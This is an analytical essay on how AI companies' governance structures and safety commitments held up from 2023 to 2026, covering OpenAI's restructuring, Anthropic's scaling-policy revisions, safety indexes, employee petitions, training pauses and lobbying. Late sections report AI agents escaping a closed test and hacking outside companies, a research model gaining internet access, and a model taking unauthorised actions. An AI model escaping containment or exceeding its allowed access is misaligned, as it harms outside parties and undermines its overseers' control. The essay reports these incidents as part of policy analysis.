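The board could still have refused and let the company collapse. But Microsoft already had a licence to much of the technology and would have gained the staff too, so the same work would have continued at an ordinary company with no nonprofit in control. OpenAI's structure denied investors a vote but did not prevent one from hiring the entire staff. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back under a new board. Of the four who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

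It is less clear that the dispute over Altman's dismissal was a test of safety. The new board commissioned a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who left, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors never told staff about a specific danger, and fewer than 700 people might have signed the letter if they had.

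### What the nonprofit kept

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left its nonprofit with shares in the company but no control over it. Some investors had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee nonprofits in those states, had the power to object. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the company completed a revised restructuring that October.

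The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The cap on investors' returns is gone. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed the restructuring, the promise of a mostly independent board and the Charter's promise to stop competing survived, but the nonprofit's governance of AGI, once somebody develops it, did not. Willison found that the clause ending Microsoft's rights once AGI is achieved also appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his principles.

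Investors therefore got most of what they wanted financially, while the nonprofit kept a legal veto that it would have lost under the first plan. It kept the veto partly because of public officials whom OpenAI could not overrule. The veto may not work in practice, because the nonprofit has roughly the powers the board had in 2023, and staff could threaten to leave again.

OpenAI also revised the mission statement in its tax filings. By 2024, the statement no longer included the word "safely" or the commitment to be "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors, according to an analysis published by the Fletcher School. The analysis treats this as an explicit signal that profit now comes before safety. A change of wording in a tax form is weak evidence of that, and the company still mentions safety when it describes its mission elsewhere.

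In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received that share. Although the promise was specific, OpenAI published no figures that outsiders could use to check whether it had been kept.

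### Anthropic's trust and its scaling policy

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so the board does not answer to investors alone. The Trust has never had a public dispute with management, so nobody knows how it would fare in one. The board must consult the Trust before changing the company's safety rules but doesn't need its consent.

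Those rules are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments that Anthropic first published in September 2023. For example, if a model became able to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If its safeguards didn't keep up with its models' abilities, Anthropic would have to delay development. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

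Anthropic has published nine versions. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records these changes, among others:

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
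| May 2025 | 2.2 | Level 3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | Anthropic may consider pausing in cases the policy does not list; the Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

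Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month that it first put Level 3 safeguards into effect. It explained that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model, so a few disloyal employees hardly affected the risk. That argument is reasonable, but the change also narrowed the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

### Pausing alone

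Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

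Its main reason is the collective-action problem. It adds that a developer that paused alone would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

Anthropic's policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on where rivals stand. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

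- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
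- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

In the first case, Anthropic would spend its lead on safety, much as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the second, it would act like a player in a stag hunt, who holds back if everyone else does. Neither case covers a close race against even one careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in that situation, which it wrote had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

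Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the rewrite in a post explaining it. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the old policy's safeguards on its own, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers.

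In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describe another problem with the old policy. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. They disliked the rewrite at first, but they already thought an actual pause was unlikely, and they came to prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse.

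People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did. In its defence, Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and since 2024 a footnote had allowed it to lower its safeguards in some circumstances. But Williams and Freund note that many people thought the pause commitment was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. Anthropic kept its promise as written, but the promise was weaker than it looked. The episode also shows that under self-governance a company can rewrite a rule just before it has to obey it.

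### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals

Many safety policies now allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the policy allowed it if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic wrote in a 2025 footnote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

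OpenAI adopted its own clause in April 2025. It applies if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", in which case OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line as soon as it appeared. The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is stricter than that short version. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has acted. It may then lower its safeguards only if:

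- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

Anthropic's footnote had no such floor, and Anthropic could act on a forecast of what a rival was about to do. OpenAI's floor prevents it from becoming the least careful developer, but that developer's safeguards set the floor. Suppose five companies have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and a sixth releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 30. If all six had OpenAI's clause, the first five could each drop to 31 and still be more protective than the sixth.

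The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent much of this, but each company applies it to its own decision. If each cut adds a little danger, five companies can each honestly conclude that their own cut hardly matters, even though the combined effect is large.

The clause is more reasonable for some dangers than for others. A terrorist refused by one company's model can turn to another's, so strict safeguards achieve less once an equally capable model is available without them. That reasoning doesn't apply to the danger of a model escaping its developer's control. A rival's poorly safeguarded system doesn't make a company's own system any safer, and a second such system adds another chance of an accident.

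Anthropic's promise to match rivals' better safeguards works in the opposite direction, and a few promises like it could raise standards. But it applies only where matching a safeguard would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival, and it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything. Such a promise obliges a company to adopt only safeguards it can readily afford, even though a careless rival can excuse it from the most expensive ones.

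### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. Google also promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, but withdrew that promise in February 2025. Google DeepMind has since extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

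The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, credits Meta with a more detailed framework than before, but found that the company undermines its reasonable whistleblowing policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. At xAI, Musk's AI company, it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure that connects a breached danger threshold to a release decision.

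According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the grading panel, said companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim overstates what OpenAI and Anthropic have written. OpenAI's clause rules out a meaningful increase in overall risk, and Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards. But neither policy still guarantees that the company will stop if it can't make a new model safe.

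### Audits and scores

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed marking scheme based on these commitments to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scheme gives credit only for public evidence, a company with excellent security that it kept secret would also score zero.

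At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Compliance with the promise to publish was fairly good. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. xAI produced a draft on time, missed its own deadline for a final version and finished it in August 2025. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai both signed in Seoul, but in mid-2026 the *AI Safety Index* still listed neither as having published a full framework.

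Most companies kept their promise to publish a safety framework, which was easy to check, but the frameworks did poorly when assessed. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, with scores from 8 to 35 percent. Four of the leading developers have since weakened their promise to stop, which is much harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

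For the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the leading scores were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. On existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling much more powerful AI, no company got more than a D+ and six failed.

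These grades are informed opinions more than measurements. The experts chose their own weights, the institute publishes only their averages, and several of the graders are well known for their concern about AI risk. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, since harsh graders would be harsh on every company. Being graded may also influence the companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had answered the index's survey for the first time.

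In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied large companies in general, not just AI developers. They collected 539 public documents for the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, then checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first coding, and people reviewed every result. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62 percent, plus or minus about 8 percentage points.

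Saeri and colleagues compared these results with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which experts rated competitive pressure to neglect safety among the most severe risks. Almost no company mentioned that pressure. Companies talk most about the harms that regulators and customers already ask about. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

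The study measured only which risks companies acknowledge, and a company can manage a risk without mentioning it. The sample also left out developers that were not publicly listed in December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors of existential risk in its 2026 prospectus, so the gap may be narrower among the companies developing the most advanced AI.

### Promises kept at a cost

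Companies have also kept expensive promises. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that a model had passed its biological weapons threshold, so it put in place the stricter safeguards it had promised. It built filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and it expected the required security work to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees. It later described the cost as reasonable.

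OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards, even during development, for any model with "Critical" capabilities, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before building such a model. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had paused some training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring used about 20 percent extra computing power.

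On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking and would need stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, it explained in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. So OpenAI paid for real safeguards, but it was making up some of the rules as it went along. It also acted after an embarrassing break-in, when doing nothing would also have hurt the company.

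In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. That same month, the company gave up its commitment to pause. Refusing the Pentagon lost Anthropic a customer but won it admirers among the public and its own staff, and it could still build stronger models. If it had paused for long, it could have fallen behind other leading AI companies.

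### Why the promises changed

If the incentive argument is right, companies will loosen promises that would slow them down shortly before those promises begin to bind. Anthropic's record fits this prediction fairly well. The company explained that it was restructuring its policy before reaching the higher safety levels, where the requirements would have been hardest to meet. Over the policy's nine versions, the company's duties to publish and accept review mostly grew, while its duty to stop shrank.

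Honest learning explains other parts of the record better. Nobody in 2023 knew how hard it would be to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a policy that never changed would have been a bad one. Anthropic also added thresholds in its early revisions, and its risk reports cover some models it uses only internally, which a company interested only in speed would be unlikely to volunteer. But a company that revised its policy only because of what it learned should sometimes find that it needs to be more willing to stop. Between 2024 and mid-2026, AI became much more capable and safety tests became less reliable, and both seem like reasons for a stronger commitment to pause.

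The third explanation is political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act by the time its models approached its thresholds, and its original plan made much less sense when they did not. The same change in Washington could explain why several companies retreated at about the same time. This explanation overlaps with the incentive argument, because a law that bound every rival would have removed much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. But a separate prediction follows if politics was the main obstacle: Anthropic will restore a firm commitment to stop once its competitors are under the same legal duty. If it resists such a duty or finds new reasons for flexibility, the political explanation will look like an excuse.

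Written promises also do not always predict what a company does. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, and OpenAI never delivered computing power it had publicly promised.

### The missing comparison group

To know whether these structures made AI safer, researchers would need to know what the same companies would have done without them. Comparing Anthropic with xAI doesn't show this. Anthropic has more detailed rules and better grades, but its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and might have been just as careful without a written policy. Comparing a company with its own past is also inconclusive, because AI capabilities, competition and politics all changed in the same years.

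Outsiders also see failures more easily than successes. Journalists report it when a company abandons a promise, but the public may never hear that an engineer delayed a launch by a month because the policy required another test. Anthropic says its policy forced it to treat safeguards as a condition of launching new models. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it because the evidence is inside the company.

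Saeri and colleagues cite a study of a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, which had the same energy prices and technology but were not subject to the rule. AI researchers could make a similar comparison when a law covers some developers and not others. They would need to record each company's safeguards, testing time and delayed releases before the law takes effect, but most companies don't publish this information.

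## What company leaders and staff say, compared with what companies do

People inside AI companies have warned about their own technology for years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies went on to build much stronger models, which broke no promise because the statement included no call to slow down.

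Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he had come to favour slowing down, and so had many of his staff and rivals.

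### The petition of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved the list of signers that day and counted 1,134, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter signed anonymously. The next day, Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 1,200 and named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison.

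The signers wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting AI. Governments and industry might therefore need a way to gain time, they wrote. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their explanation that nobody was already slowing down because each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

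The petition made a modest request. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signers wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, and did not ask anyone to change speed now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and both could do so without changing what they were doing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. That may explain both why the signers asked for so little and why so many senior people felt able to sign.

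Some went further in their own comments. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they want to survive.

### A launch, a warning and a resignation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday in early September. That Sunday its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay called "An Alien Mind" that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same day, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Two days later it announced that an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios reported these events in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

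Pachocki did not contradict his company's launch. He said "for much longer" without giving a date by which OpenAI would have to slow down, which leaves room for several more releases.

Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, a serving head of alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger. He replied that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

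Coxon and Hubinger both signed the July petition, but Coxon then resigned while Hubinger stayed in his job, so people who largely agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, because he had to give something up. Hubinger may be equally sincere and believe that he can do more good by staying.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every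 frontier developer to act as if the break-in had been its own.

Altman agreed with the essay within hours and promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right." Two days later, Trump called the idea behind the essay a "sick conspiracy". Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since.

### The statements of November

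In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on a shared measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a regulator could in principle bar companies from going below a set level until they prove that their safeguards work.

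Altman and Brockman built on this in their 30 November memo. They want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

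Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's memo a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a speed limit is still a limit even if the authorities sometimes raise it. But Downes would be right if OpenAI were to decide for itself when to raise the limit.

In his second essay, published the same day, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's position in June, when, according to Axios, it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants a way to pause but hopes nobody will need it.

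Staff were more alarmed than the essays suggest. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

### Pauses, delays and releases

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) described this and similar incidents as a warning shot. Anthropic also reported two incidents in late July, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

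Both companies responded by pausing some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks. OpenAI paused twice, the second time because a research model had gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Between and after these pauses, the leading companies continued to announce stronger models:

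| 2026 | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic discloses that it paused training of unreleased models |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| October | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon and, two weeks later, the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon |
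| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week training delay and a 14-day wait |

The summer pauses suggest that AI companies can slow down for a few weeks without a law, at least when a rival has paused too and a public embarrassment gives both a reason. OpenAI paused in August and released a leading model in September. Nobody has tested whether a company could pause for six months and stay competitive.

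Anthropic's November delay is different because no incident prompted it. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the security of the company's model weights and the model's alignment. He also confirmed that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule.

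Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these steps with a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models during the delay, and the postponed training run then benefits from what they learned.

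The 14-day wait causes more delay because it applies again each time Anthropic trains a better model. The table gives the estimated delay to three milestones. The figures for the first two come from Lifland, and those for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's latest model.

| Waiting period | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
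|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These estimates depend on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He assumes that Anthropic keeps the shorter one in place throughout the period of rapid progress, though the company has promised only an experiment covering models that advance the frontier. However, Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. All the numbers are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could be much longer or shorter. They also come from a model in which AI soon speeds up research enormously, and a reader who doubts that has reason to give the exact number of days little weight.

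Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much more critical. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the details, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He optimistically assumes six more generations of models before the critical point. Even if each wait delayed everything by the full 14 days, six would add up to 84 days.

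Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a legally required 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year, and Anthropic's own two-week wait would add about five weeks. If OpenAI or Google is close behind, the world gains even less time, because a rival can use the two weeks to catch up.

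But the forecasters measured only how long the training delay holds back dangerous capabilities, which was not its main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its next model against theft, the delay will have been worthwhile even though it barely slows the development of those capabilities.

### Outsiders with desks inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to carry out their promises on embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though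 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Karpf had criticised the idea before either company put it into practice. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that they are backed by the threat of enormous fines. He thinks Anthropic's evaluators will be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away.

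Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills, doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that, would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people who had invested heavily in the company.

Early signs are better than Karpf feared. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR has questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report, while agreeing that the risk is low. So the evaluators can disagree with their host in public. They have not yet faced the much harder test of reporting something that would make Anthropic lose a major launch. A law of the kind Amodei now supports would stop companies from withdrawing evaluators' access, but it would not by itself close the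 pay gap.

### Selling shares while calling for restraint

Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October, about six weeks after Amodei's first essay (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*). Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says his concern clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions, because "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, drew up a longer list in October. Four of his nine charges concern Anthropic's efforts to grow and speed up:

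- it is designing its own chips
- it has made deals for $500 billion of computing power
- its model Claude leads 26 percent of AI development tasks
- it spends a great deal of computing power on speeding up AI research.

The other five concern its weaker safety policy and its dealings with the public and Congress.

Amodei answered in detail. He called the first four ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and said the changes to the safety policy gave the company flexibility it needed. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three other matters better, including a letter to Congress and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". In the letter, which it later retracted in part, Anthropic blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders on a faulty set-up rather than misaligned goals. The remark also contradicts Amodei's account of the race to the top, which he says still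 works to some extent for a company that is behind.

He then listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that substantially hurt its own interests. It supported state safety laws, delayed its Mythos model, put strict biological safeguards on its products, refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies and fought the Pentagon. Amodei argues that these far outweigh Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agrees that they hurt Anthropic's interests, but thinks circumstances forced it to act in several cases.

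Like refusing the Pentagon, the other steps on Amodei's list cost Anthropic revenue but did not stop it from building its next model, so they are weaker evidence that it will slow down. Amodei's point that Calvin's first four items came earlier also helps his case less than it seems to. He now says the main reason to slow down is AI that improves AI, and Anthropic still has the chips team, computing contracts and research programme that make such AI possible.

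### What companies ask lawmakers for

Lobbying is a better guide to what a company wants than an essay by its chief executive, because lobbyists pursue results and mostly work in private. It is also harder to study. American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took. The clearest evidence therefore comes from fights over particular bills.

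California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to undergo yearly outside audits. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company xAI. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later California passed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and Amodei says the company had argued for a stronger version. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European arrangements.

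OpenAI seems to have kept resisting audits in 2026. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored his state's frontier AI law, said in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores is a critic of the industry, and OpenAI may have objected to the proposals' details rather than their aim. But within days of his accusation, Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Together, the lobbying and the promise suggest that OpenAI accepts outside scrutiny more readily when it can set the terms.

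OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted to Axios that the company did not yet have such a policy.

Anthropic has also asked for less in private than in public. In October somebody leaked a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and critics said it would have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things it would like to see passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand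 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that people understand a draft bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for, and that the terms were bad even as a compromise.

Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. Either Anthropic changed its position after the criticism or its lobbyists had been asking for less than its chief executive wanted. Anthropic's next draft should show which of these explanations is right.

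The companies also disagree about export controls and open models. Anthropic supports three bills to tighten controls on advanced chips, while OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, according to Mowshowitz. In July nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The AI Daily Brief reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, that OpenAI joined after a short delay, and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic says it has never called for a ban on open models.

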